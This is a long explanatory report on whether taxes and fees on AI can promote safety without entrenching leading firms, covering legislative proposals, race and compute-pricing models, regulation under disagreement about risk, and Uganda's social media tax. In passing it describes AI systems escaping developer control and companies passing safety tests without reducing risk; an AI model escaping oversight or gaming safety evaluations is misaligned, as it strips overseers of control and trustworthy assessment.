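# Can taxes and fees steer AI development toward safety without entrenching incumbents?

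## What AI taxes and fees are meant to do

AI taxes and fees are compulsory charges on companies that build, host, sell or use AI. A fee pays for something specific, such as a licence or a regulator's work, while a tax does not. Until a few years ago, the subject was mostly a theoretical dispute about "robot taxes" on employers who replace staff with machines. By late 2026, members of the US Congress had written several bills, Virginia's legislature had approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, and New York had passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to pay for their own supervision.

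Most AI taxes and fees are meant to raise revenue. Taxes on labour bring in about three-quarters of US federal revenue, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group. If software takes over work that people now do for wages, that revenue will shrink. The companies that stand to gain currently pay little tax. Ramzanali describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unprofitable, which means they owe no federal corporate income tax. The catalogue puts the combined 2025 federal tax breaks of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at $75 billion.

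Safety is a separate aim, which here means preventing severe harms, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon. A tax or fee might make such harms less likely, but it might also raise billions for job training without reducing their likelihood at all.

### A packet of cigarettes

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, set out three purposes for a tax on AI: to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute costs and gains that fall unevenly, and to fund oversight. Charges on tobacco also serve several purposes. Taxes make cigarettes more expensive, so some people smoke less, and they also raise money. The paper cites two tobacco precedents: California raised its tobacco taxes after Proposition 56 in 2016 and spent part of the proceeds on anti-smoking lessons in schools, and the Food and Drug Administration,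 which regulates tobacco in the United States, covers some of its costs by charging tobacco companies.

A corrective tax addresses an *externality*, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. Cigarette smoke drifting into a neighbour's flat is one example. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that taxes could, in the right circumstances, deal with such costs. A *Pigouvian tax* equals the external harm of one more unit of an activity, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. If one more packet of cigarettes does $2 of harm to other people, the tax is $2, and only smokers who still want the packet at the higher price buy it.

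A tax that stops an activity collects nothing from it. Suppose a town buys 1,000 packets of cigarettes a week. A tax of $1 a packet cuts sales to 900 and brings in $900. A tax of $5 cuts sales to 100 and brings in only $500. A tax high enough to end smoking would raise nothing for the school lessons. Gordon and Patel likewise argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also reduces its own revenue, while one that raises substantial money can probably do little to slow AI down.

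This conflict matters least when the purpose is to fund a regulator, because regulators cost little compared with the size of the industry they oversee. Faivre and Cen report that federal appropriations for 2026 set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models. A charge too small to change any company's plans could cover that many times over. But the money reaches the regulator only if the law reserves it for that use. Otherwise it goes into general spending.

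Taxes also cause a loss that doesn't appear in the treasury's accounts. When the $1 tax stops the sale of a hundred packets, the government gets nothing from those packets and the people who would have bought them go without. Economists call this loss from changed behaviour, which comes on top of the money the tax collects, the *excess burden*. With cigarettes, the relief to bystanders may well outweigh it. A tax on all use of AI is harder to defend this way, because it discourages a hospital's use of a model as well as a hacker's.

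The company that sends a tax to the government doesn't necessarily bear its cost. If a shop adds 80 cents of a $1 cigarette tax to its price, the *pass-through*, meaning the share of a tax that the liable company adds to its prices, is 80%. The tax's *incidence*, meaning who ends up poorer because of it as opposed to who is legally liable for it, then falls mostly on smokers. Whether that matters depends on the tax's aim. Faivre and Cen note that corrective taxes often work by raising prices, which reduces demand. But pass-through undermines a tax that legislators intend to make rich companies pay more.

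### Where a charge can attach

An AI product reaches its users through a chain of companies. Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors to data centre operators, which supply *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Engineers often count compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours. Developers use compute to make models, and a *frontier developer* trains models at or near the most capable level of the time. Business customers then build the models into their own products for ordinary users. Developers usually charge for language models by the *token*, the unit of text or data that a model reads and produces.

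A government can put a charge at any of these points. The *tax base* is the quantity it charges on. For chips, the base might be the import price, and for a data centre, it might be electricity, water or receipts. For a developer, it might be the compute used in training, revenue or shares, and for the developer's customers, the tokens they buy. The existing tax closest to a tax on AI revenue is the *digital services tax* (DST), which applies to the gross revenue that large online platforms earn from users in a country. The law can also set a *threshold* at any of these points, which is the size in revenue or compute below which a company is exempt from a charge or rule.

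The choice of link matters a good deal for safety. Faivre and Cen argue that a harm that grows with use, such as demand for electricity, suits a charge close to the customer. They would place the charge upstream when the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, such as the unrestricted availability of powerful models without guardrails. A tax on tokens largely misses the training stage because it applies only after the developer has built the model and put it on sale.

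Key terms are hard to define at every stage of the chain. For example, it is unclear whether a firm counts as a developer if it trains someone else's model a little further for its own purposes. Almost all downstream companies do something like this, according to Faivre and Cen, and a tax on every form of training could push them to use models off the shelf instead. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, questioned even the simplest units, asking in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token.

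### What governments and legislators have proposed

Of the 34 entries in Ramzanali's catalogue, ten concern data centres, ten AI companies and their products, four automation by employers, three the collection and sale of data, and two chips. The other five are general reforms, such as a wealth tax or a higher corporate income tax, that would also affect AI. Ramzanali does not recommend any entry over the others. The catalogue's summary lists six aims, none of which is making models safer: public revenue, a fair contribution from the companies, payment for the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, fewer layoffs, less speculative investment and a check on concentrated power.

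The largest proposal by dollar value came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require every company with annual AI receipts of $200 million or more to make a one-time transfer of half its equity to a public fund. Companies that passed that threshold later would owe the same. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* would come to more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The tax journalist Maureen Leddy explained in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. A model counts towards those services only if its training used more than a set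 amount of compute, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

Concern about jobs led Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, to propose an AI Horizon Fund in his office's 2025 roadmap, *AI for America*. The leading AI companies would pay into the fund, which would not depend on yearly votes in Congress. The roadmap did not settle on a charge, but it listed heavy use of power, water and land, profits from AI-driven advertising, and windfall revenue as possible bases. The money would go to apprenticeships, college courses, more generous unemployment insurance, and energy and water systems. Kelly also mentions "responsible deployment"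 as something the fund would support, but the two kinds of initiative the roadmap sets out for it are preparing workers and building infrastructure. A year later Kelly had legislation for the fund, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) again describes its purpose as dealing with job losses.

Other Democrats had similar goals. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for a tax on the energy that data centres use to fund health care, guaranteed jobs and education, Roll Call reported in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, covered bills and drafts from August 2026, including Representative Greg Casar's tax on tokens and Senator Ron Wyden's tax on data centres' receipts, both mainly for workers displaced by AI. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon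 proposed charging data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year for housing, public lands, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure. That is 176 times the most that the federal testing office could receive in 2026.

The charges already in force are fewer and odder. According to Faivre and Cen, Virginia's electricity tax appears to be the first of its kind in the United States. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The tariff was part of a deal that gives the government a cut of Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to Axios's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). The official justification was national security, but the law firm Pillsbury describes the arrangement as permission to sell in exchange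 for a 25% fee. The arrangement also gives the government a reason to want more sales, because it earns money on each one.

### Where safety comes in

New York's charge is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Under the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the largest frontier developers must pay a pro rata share of the running costs of the office that monitors them, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a *supervisory fee*, a charge on regulated companies that funds the regulator's work. Any gain in safety comes from how the office uses the money. The fee itself gives developers no reason to train safer models, because they owe the same amount either way.

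A *risk-based levy* would give a company a reason to reduce the danger of what it does, because the rate rises with that danger as measured. Faivre and Cen discuss a version in which companies pay less tax if their systems do well on public tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They also note that companies could pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk.

The same two researchers treat catastrophic risk as an externality because companies keep the gains from building the most powerful models while everyone shares the danger. They suggest taxing unusually high profits because such a tax reaches the large firms that gain most from work at this scale. They concede that it does not price any particular harm at the margin, so a company would owe the same on a dollar of profit from a carefully tested model as on a dollar from a reckless one. They mention, as an alternative,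 a charge on models above a certain size, measured in training compute or parameters, but they consider such cut-offs brittle and expect companies to restructure around them.

Sanders comes closer than the other legislators to making safety an aim of a tax. When he announced the bill, he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions, and half of the votes is enough to stop any motion that needs a majority. One seat would go to someone with expertise in AI safety and another to a representative of public safety interests. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the legal scholars whose article came before the bill call it an important step in mitigating the risks of AI. But public safety is only one of five goals in the commission's mandate, alongside worker welfare, fair competition,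 the environment and financial solvency. The fund would also send cheques to every household, which gives voters a stake in the growth of the companies it is supposed to restrain. Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a government which owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally.

Opponents of these taxes often agree that the taxes would slow AI, but they see this as a drawback. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told Roll Call, adding that development would then go elsewhere. Slower development is safer only if developers use the extra time to make their models safer and less careful developers do not take their place.

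The first test of any charge as a safety measure is whether it lowers the risk, either by changing what developers do or by paying for someone to check on them. The second is whether it helps or hurts challengers competing with the leading companies. A policy causes *entrenchment* when it gives established companies a lasting advantage over challengers and new entrants. Faivre and Cen see reasons to expect a tax to help challengers and reasons to expect it to hurt them. Small firms already know how to file taxes, whereas a new safety rule may force them to hire compliance staff. But the largest AI companies can afford to lobby for exemptions and shift the cost to smaller firms further down the supply chain.

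A charge can do well on one test and badly on the other. The Sanders tax would fall first on the leading AI companies and give the public votes it could use to restrain them. But it would also take half the equity of any challenger within 90 days of its AI sales reaching $200 million, and investors would know that when deciding whether to back one.

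## When charging for AI development makes it safer

### The textbook case

A small example shows how a Pigouvian tax is supposed to work. Suppose an AI lab gains 100x − 5x² million dollars from x units of development. One more unit is worth 100 − 10x million dollars, so each unit is worth less than the last. The lab stops at x = 10, where another unit would be worth nothing and its total gain is $500 million.

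Each unit also does $30 million of harm to people outside the lab. Ten units do $300 million of harm, which leaves a net benefit of $200 million. If the government charges the lab $30 million a unit, the lab stops once another unit is worth less than the tax, at x = 7. Its gain before tax falls to $455 million, the harm falls to $210 million, and the net benefit rises to $245 million. The three units that the lab gave up were worth $45 million to it and would have done $90 million of harm to everyone else. The government also collects $210 million, but this is a transfer from the lab, so the improvement would be just as large if the government returned the money to the lab as a lump sum.

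The tax works only under certain conditions. The government has to know the harm and be able to count the units, which is already hard. Every unit has to do the same harm, no matter which lab produces it or when. The lab's gain can't depend on what its rivals do. The tax also changes only how much the lab develops. If its engineers found a way to halve the harm of each unit, the tax would give the lab no reason to use it, because the lab would still owe $30 million a unit. Frontier AI violates most of these conditions, and economists have worked out what happens to the tax when they don't hold.

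### Dearer compute in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, dropped the condition about rivals. In their model, several labs buy compute and split it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. The winner takes a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody wins anything and every lab bears a cost. Two equations describe what compute buys:

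performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive a lab is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The important term, θ, measures how much harder it gets to keep a system safe as the system becomes more capable. The "safety tax" in the paper's subtitle refers to this trade-off between safety and performance, not to a government tax.

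The central result is that, for identical labs, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Loosely, performance has to scale faster than safety. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling compute doubles performance, and a lab quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the extra safety compute doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but the doubled performance divides them by four, so the lab ends up with half its original odds. If θ is 0.5, the doubled performance divides the odds by only 1.4, so the lab is safer than before. A tax on compute leads labs to buy less for both purposes, which makes them safer where θ is high and more dangerous where it is low.

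Whether a compute tax improves safety depends on how safety scales with compute, which is hard to estimate. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on this than on how performance scales. They cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful, which would count against a tax. But those models were much weaker than 2026 models, and avoiding rude or harmful answers is a different problem from keeping control of a system that can do its own research.

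The model also covers governments that charge labs different prices. A large enough subsidy to a single lab makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured one can use its cheap compute for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed, because a lab that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would keep developing it even without rivals. A subsidy too small to stop the other labs from competing can make things worse.

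Modest subsidies, such as halving one lab's compute price, have less intuitive effects. When safety gets much harder with performance, subsidising the stronger lab is better than subsidising the weaker one. The stronger lab feels less pressure and can use some caution, whereas a subsidised weaker lab catches up and still cuts corners on safety. At the highest values of θ, it is best to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the more careful lab helps if the other lab thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But if the careful lab is simply the one that would suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its reckless rival is often better, because the careful lab won't cut as many corners to keep up.

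These results bear on taxes because an exemption is a kind of discount. Compared with a compute tax on everyone, a tax that exempts labs below a threshold makes compute relatively cheaper for them. If those labs are serious contenders and θ is high, the exemption brings them closer to the leader, which increases competition but may also make the race more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra. They computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, so the claims are well tested but not proven. Labs in the model can't enter or leave the race. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes price changes alone as not especially promising. It suggests that taxes or subsidies tied to what labs do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably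 work much better.

### How much faster labs go when they race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race quantitatively. Three labs each devote a fixed 5% of their compute to safety research and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

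Racing labs in this model put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Under that rule, the labs would cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down helps in the model because safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later stage.

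Racing labs depart from the common rule for two reasons. First, a catastrophe harms all three labs, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own loss, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Second, the lab counts its better odds of winning the prize as a gain, although those odds come from the other two labs and the industry as a whole gains nothing. As a result, a racing lab requires a cut in hazard 33 times as large as the industry would require before accepting another month of delay. About nine-tenths of the cut it requires is due to the contest for the prize.

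One of Gan's variations comes close to testing a Pigouvian tax. Each lab has to count all the hazard its own research creates, including the loss to its rivals, but the prize still goes to whoever is ahead. Gan does not call this a tax, but a correct tax on the hazard to the other labs would have the same effect. Research falls from 50% of compute to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. The 33% is still more than five times the figure under the common rule, because the labs are still racing for the prize. A tax that also covered the losses of everyone outside the industry, which neither calculation includes, would be higher and would slow the labs further.

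Each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, they spend 11% of compute on research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, they spend all the compute that isn't reserved for safety on research, and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger at a given research share. If every lab brings its own danger, each may slow down somewhat as more labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated. The right tax rate therefore depends on how many labs there are.

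A charge on one lab, or a promise by it, achieves much less than a rule for all. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but does not limit speed. If such audits got every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would also put more compute into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

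All of these figures are calibrated illustrations, and the most striking ones are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but the contest for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no strength of contest makes labs choose the 50% share. The direction of the effect is more robust. Labs that share a danger and compete for a prize will go faster than they would if they chose a speed together, and a tax on the danger alone corrects only part of the excess speed.

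### Where compute for safety should come from

More compute for safety research has to come from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The paper uses the same illustrative scenario, but with only one lab, which a regulator controls. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

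Moving a unit of compute into safety research improves safety more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Either source adds the same amount of safety research, but taking the unit from capability research also slows the lab down, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. The slower lab spends longer at each dangerous level, which adds hazard, but on balance a unit from capability research removes 25% more hazard in the baseline than a unit from customers. The slowdown also postpones the end of the race, when the lab no longer needs capability research and can give that compute to its customers. The more of that compute customers could use, the more they lose from the delay.

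That puts the break-even point at customers using 63.5% of the lab's compute after the race. If they could use more, it is better to take the safety compute from customers now; if less, some should come from capability research too. Gan allows the regulator to reduce customers' services during the period by up to 11.5%. Within that limit, taking compute only from customers, and using more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered that chance by less than one percentage point more.

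Whether the compute should come from customers or capability research depends on how much the regulator asks for. Each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so capability research becomes the better source as the amount grows. The choice also depends on how the lab uses its compute today. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, cutting it is the better choice even if customers could use everything it frees.

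Gan's regulator also decides where the compute goes, which a tax on tokens or training compute doesn't do. A tax on tokens makes it less profitable to serve customers, so a lab could move the idle chips into capability research, which in these models would speed up the race and raise the risk. A tax on training compute doesn't have this side effect, but it doesn't direct chips to safety research either.

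### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

We have assumed so far that everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is, but in reality people disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers, while Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner, has dismissed such fears as overblown. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that such disagreement is enough to make a Pigouvian tax fail if the government can't see what a developer believes.

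In one model, a developer has a new algorithm that may harm people who don't use it, and any harm grows with the number of users. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone or try it on a limited group first. The developer tends to be more optimistic than the rest of society.

A government might first try to tax harm after it happens. Even if the tax matches the harm, it may not deter a developer that underestimates that harm. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, and society expects it to do $80 million of harm, but the developer expects only $10 million. The developer releases the product because it expects to pay only $10 million in tax, and is later surprised by a larger bill. Had it also expected $80 million of harm, it would have held the product back, because the expected tax would have exceeded its revenue.

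It makes more sense to charge in advance, using the government's own estimate. This works when the only decision is whether to release a product. The government charges nothing if the product's benefits exceed its expected harm and takes all the revenue if they don't, so no developer releases a product that fails the test. Setting the charge is harder for the trial before release, because a larger trial is more likely to reveal a danger but exposes more people to it. Optimistic developers want larger trials because they expect good results and profitable sales afterwards. A tax on each trial user makes trials smaller, but with a single rate, the most optimistic developers would still run trials that were too large, while the more worried ones would run trials that were too small.

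In principle, the government could charge each developer a different rate based on how risky the developer believes AI to be. Under the formula that Guerreiro and colleagues derive, optimists would pay more. But then every developer would claim to be worried, and the government has no way to check.

They propose a two-stage rule. When a new algorithm is uncertain enough to be dangerous, the regulator sets the largest number of people who may use it in a trial. After the trial, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. If there is little uncertainty to begin with, the developer can release the algorithm at once. The regulator doesn't need to know what anyone believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and will run a trial as large as the rule allows. A tax could achieve the same result only if it jumped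 sharply at the limit, for instance by confiscating all revenue from a developer that exceeded it, which would effectively ban larger trials.

Limited liability further weakens taxes on past harm. If a developer can never owe more than it earned from sales, it has no reason to worry about damage beyond that amount, so the tax fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. This is a serious problem for the largest disasters, which no company could pay for.

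In some cases, though, a tax works better. Guerreiro and colleagues expect charges for realised harm to work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides largely agree, and the government can trace harm to a particular product and make its developer pay. These conditions fit an ordinary defective product better than a loss of control over an AI system.

The model behind the two-stage rule has only one developer, so it leaves out racing. The regulator's beliefs also serve as the standard of what is good for society, which makes its approval look better than it would if regulators were sometimes too timid or too close to the industry. The second stage relies on being able to undo a release. When that is impossible, as when a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, the best policy under the model's assumptions is to allow or forbid the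 release at the outset. For the gravest risks, the most important limit is that the rule starts when a product reaches users, so an AI model that escaped during training would do its harm before the first stage began.

### The first lab to reach a new level

The textbook tax charges every unit the same because every unit does the same harm, as with carbon dioxide. Such a tax may not suit AI models. In 2023 Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training that would rise with the size of the model and the amount of data. They set the rate in their example so that a model like the original ChatGPT would owe $1 billion, which they estimated was 200 times the cost of a training run, while a small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little. They said they wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

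The first reader to comment on the proposal objected to its comparison with carbon. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a more capable model than any before it pushes the whole field forward, and the companies that later match it add much less risk. Once a stronger model exists, charging $1 billion for a ChatGPT-level model would not reduce the risk of extinction. The commenter suggested that a levy should apply only to models close to the current state of the art, for example those with at least 30% as many parameters as the largest, and should increase the further a model is above that threshold.

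The objection also matters for entrenchment. A flat tax on training charges latecomers the full amount for repeating what the leaders have already done. Sammet and Wale admit that companies that trained large models before the tax took effect would have a strong advantage, because governments couldn't tax them retroactively. A charge that moves with the frontier would put the burden on the leaders. But it might also narrow their lead over rivals, which can be dangerous in the model of Jensen and colleagues.

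The objection is strongest if the danger comes from discovering a new capability, because the first lab then does nearly all the harm. But followers may matter just as much if the danger depends on how many people can use that capability, particularly when a follower gives its model away without safeguards. A terrorist may get hold of the tenth model that can help design a pathogen, even though that model is no technical breakthrough. Each lab might also lose control of its own system, in which case ten labs are more dangerous than one even if nine of them are behind. The commenter recognised that the argument rests on the intuition that a model's danger depends mainly on its size relative to the state of the art.

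The same commenter also argued against using a tax for this purpose. Taxes are attractive when there are billions of polluters, because officials can't supervise each one. But perhaps fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of winning the AI race, and the commenter thought it simpler to make them get permission from an international body before training a model beyond a certain level.

### Taxes or limits

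In the textbook case, the government could replace the tax with a limit of seven units and get the same result. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a tax and a limit lead to different results when the government is unsure what the activity is worth to the people doing it.

Suppose each unit is worth either $10 million more or $10 million less to the lab than the government expected. With the $30 million tax, the lab chooses eight units if they are worth more and six if they are worth less. With the limit, it chooses seven either way. If every unit causes $30 million of harm, the tax is better by $5 million on average, because the lab does more when development is more valuable. But if the harm of another unit is $30 million at x = 7 and rises by $20 million with each further unit, the eighth unit causes more harm than it is worth to the lab, even when its value is higher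 than expected. The limit is then better by $5 million.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is σ²(C″ + B″)/2C″². In this example, σ² is the variance of the surprise (100), C″ is how quickly the value of another unit falls (10), and B″ is minus the rate at which its harm rises (0 in the first version and −20 in the second). So the limit works better when the harm of another unit rises faster than its value falls. In such cases a small mistake in setting the tax can allow a lot of damage. Weitzman's illustration is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights and waiting to see how many turn up would be reckless, because too few could be disastrous.

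Fears about frontier AI often involve a threshold, such as a level of capability at which a system could escape its developer's control. The harm would hardly change below that level and would jump at it. A tax set slightly too low might let a lab cross the threshold, and the revenue would not make up for the harm. But much of the harm from everyday use, such as electricity consumption, rises gradually, and a tax should work well there.

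Weitzman found that prices have a greater advantage over limits when many independent producers have different costs, because a single price shifts production towards those with the lowest costs. Setting a limit for each producer can't do that unless the government knows their costs. Only a handful of labs develop frontier AI, and they use similar chips and methods, so this advantage is likely to be small.

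A weakness of limits on AI is that officials can't limit danger directly. They have to limit a proxy, such as compute or the number of parameters, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Sammet and Wale considered this when choosing the shape of their tax. Suppose the tax is $1 trillion on a model just large enough to be dangerous, and then a breakthrough makes a model half that size equally dangerous. If the tax is proportional to size, the smaller model's developer still owes $500 billion, which nobody would pay. If the tax stays near zero and then rises steeply at the supposed danger point, the developer might owe only $1 million. A strict size limit would fail in the same way, because the smaller model would be legal. The case for a limit is therefore strongest where regulators can test for the dangerous ability itself or can keep revising the limit.

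Weitzman and Guerreiro et al. both see some merit in limits, but for different reasons. In Weitzman's model the government doesn't know the producer's costs, whereas in the newer paper it doesn't know what the producer believes about the harm. The newer paper's limit on trials is also a way to find out who is right about that harm.

### Spending the money on safety

A tax that barely changes what labs do could still pay for research into making AI safe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending to reduce that risk would be worthwhile. Jones closes by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, to fund safety research, but leaves the question open.

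The estimate starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of $85,000. Jones then assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of human extinction over the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, it is worth spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations.

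Because these inputs are guesses, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%. One per cent of GDP is about $850 a year for each American, and more than a hundred times what Representative Salinas expects the proposed charge on data centres to raise. But in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the best amount would also fall to zero if spending were five times less effective than Jones assumes. So the case for a safety fund depends less on how dangerous AI is than on whether there is useful safety research to fund.

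An income tax would fund the same research as a GPU tax. Taxing GPUs instead is justified only if making compute more expensive is useful in itself, or at least does little harm. The condition that Jensen and colleagues found applies directly to that price increase. A GPU tax makes safety research more expensive along with everything else that runs on the chips, although the government could return some of the revenue to safety researchers as grants for compute.

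Publicly funded research would also reach labs that are still racing. In Gan's race model, making safety research a quarter more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 66%, because labs respond to the lower risk by racing faster. They raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%. If they kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%.

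## What taxes on digital services did to use and access

The models in the previous section predict how AI labs would respond to a charge. No tax on AI labs has run long enough to test those predictions, but several African governments have taxed people for using digital services. In some cases, researchers could compare taxed users with similar people elsewhere who were not taxed. Their results give some idea of how many people leave a service when it costs more, what they use instead and who keeps paying.

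### Uganda's social media tax

On 1 July 2018, Uganda began charging people 200 shillings, about five US cents, through their phone company for each day they used any of more than 50 online services, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. Mwesigwa (2021), writing for the digital policy group CIPESA, reports that President Yoweri Museveni wanted a "sin tax" on the consequences of what people wrote on social media, as well as more revenue. Critics thought the government mainly wanted to silence its opponents before the 2021 election.

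A tax of five cents a day is a lot in Uganda. In *Taxing dissent*, Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) calculate that paying it every day would cost about 1% of the country's GDP per person, a share equal to $1.60 a day in the United States. According to Mwesigwa, the average phone subscriber spent 10,500 shillings a month on calls, texts and data. Thirty days of the tax came to 6,000 shillings.

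Reports of how much Uganda's government expected to collect vary, mostly because they cite forecasts from different dates. When the finance ministry proposed the tax, it projected up to 486 billion shillings ($131 million) a year by 2022. By the end of July 2018 it had lowered this to 284 billion a year. The tax authority used the lower figure as its first-year target and collected 49.5 billion, or 17% of the target, according to The Citizen's *Uganda’s social media tax falls short of expected amount* (2019). The half-year figures in 256 Business News' *Uganda sees mixed fortunes from new telecom taxes* (2019) are consistent with this, with 21 billion collected against a target of 135 billion. Global Voices put the forecast at only 24 billion a quarter, but that is probably a mistake, since its article also quotes the half-year target of 135 billion.

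Enough people paid the tax to meet the target of 284 billion shillings a year, but hardly any of them paid it every day. The target required daily payments from 3.9 million people. About 8 million paid at least once in July 2018, according to SautiTech (2019), but Eagle Online's *Ugandans continue to boycott OTT tax, transact less mobile money* (2019) puts that month's receipts at just over 5 billion shillings, or about three days' tax per payer. By September there were 6.8 million payers and receipts of 3.9 billion shillings, again about three days' tax each.

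On the other days, some people stayed off social media and others got around the tax. The usual method was a *virtual private network* (VPN), which sends a phone's traffic through another computer so that the phone company can't tell which services the user visits. Many Ugandans already had one because the government had blocked social media during the 2016 election. Global Voices also describes groups that paid the tax on one phone and shared its connection, and people who waited to use the Wi-Fi at work. Officials tried to block VPNs but admitted that it was futile.

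According to Daily Monitor's *The battle to widen the tax base*, the head of the tax authority, Doris Akol, blamed VPNs and Wi-Fi for the shortfall, while the government mainly blamed VPNs in its budget papers. Neither explanation included the number of people using VPNs or Wi-Fi. The tax authority had missed its target by 83%, so it also had an incentive to blame evasion rather than its own forecast.

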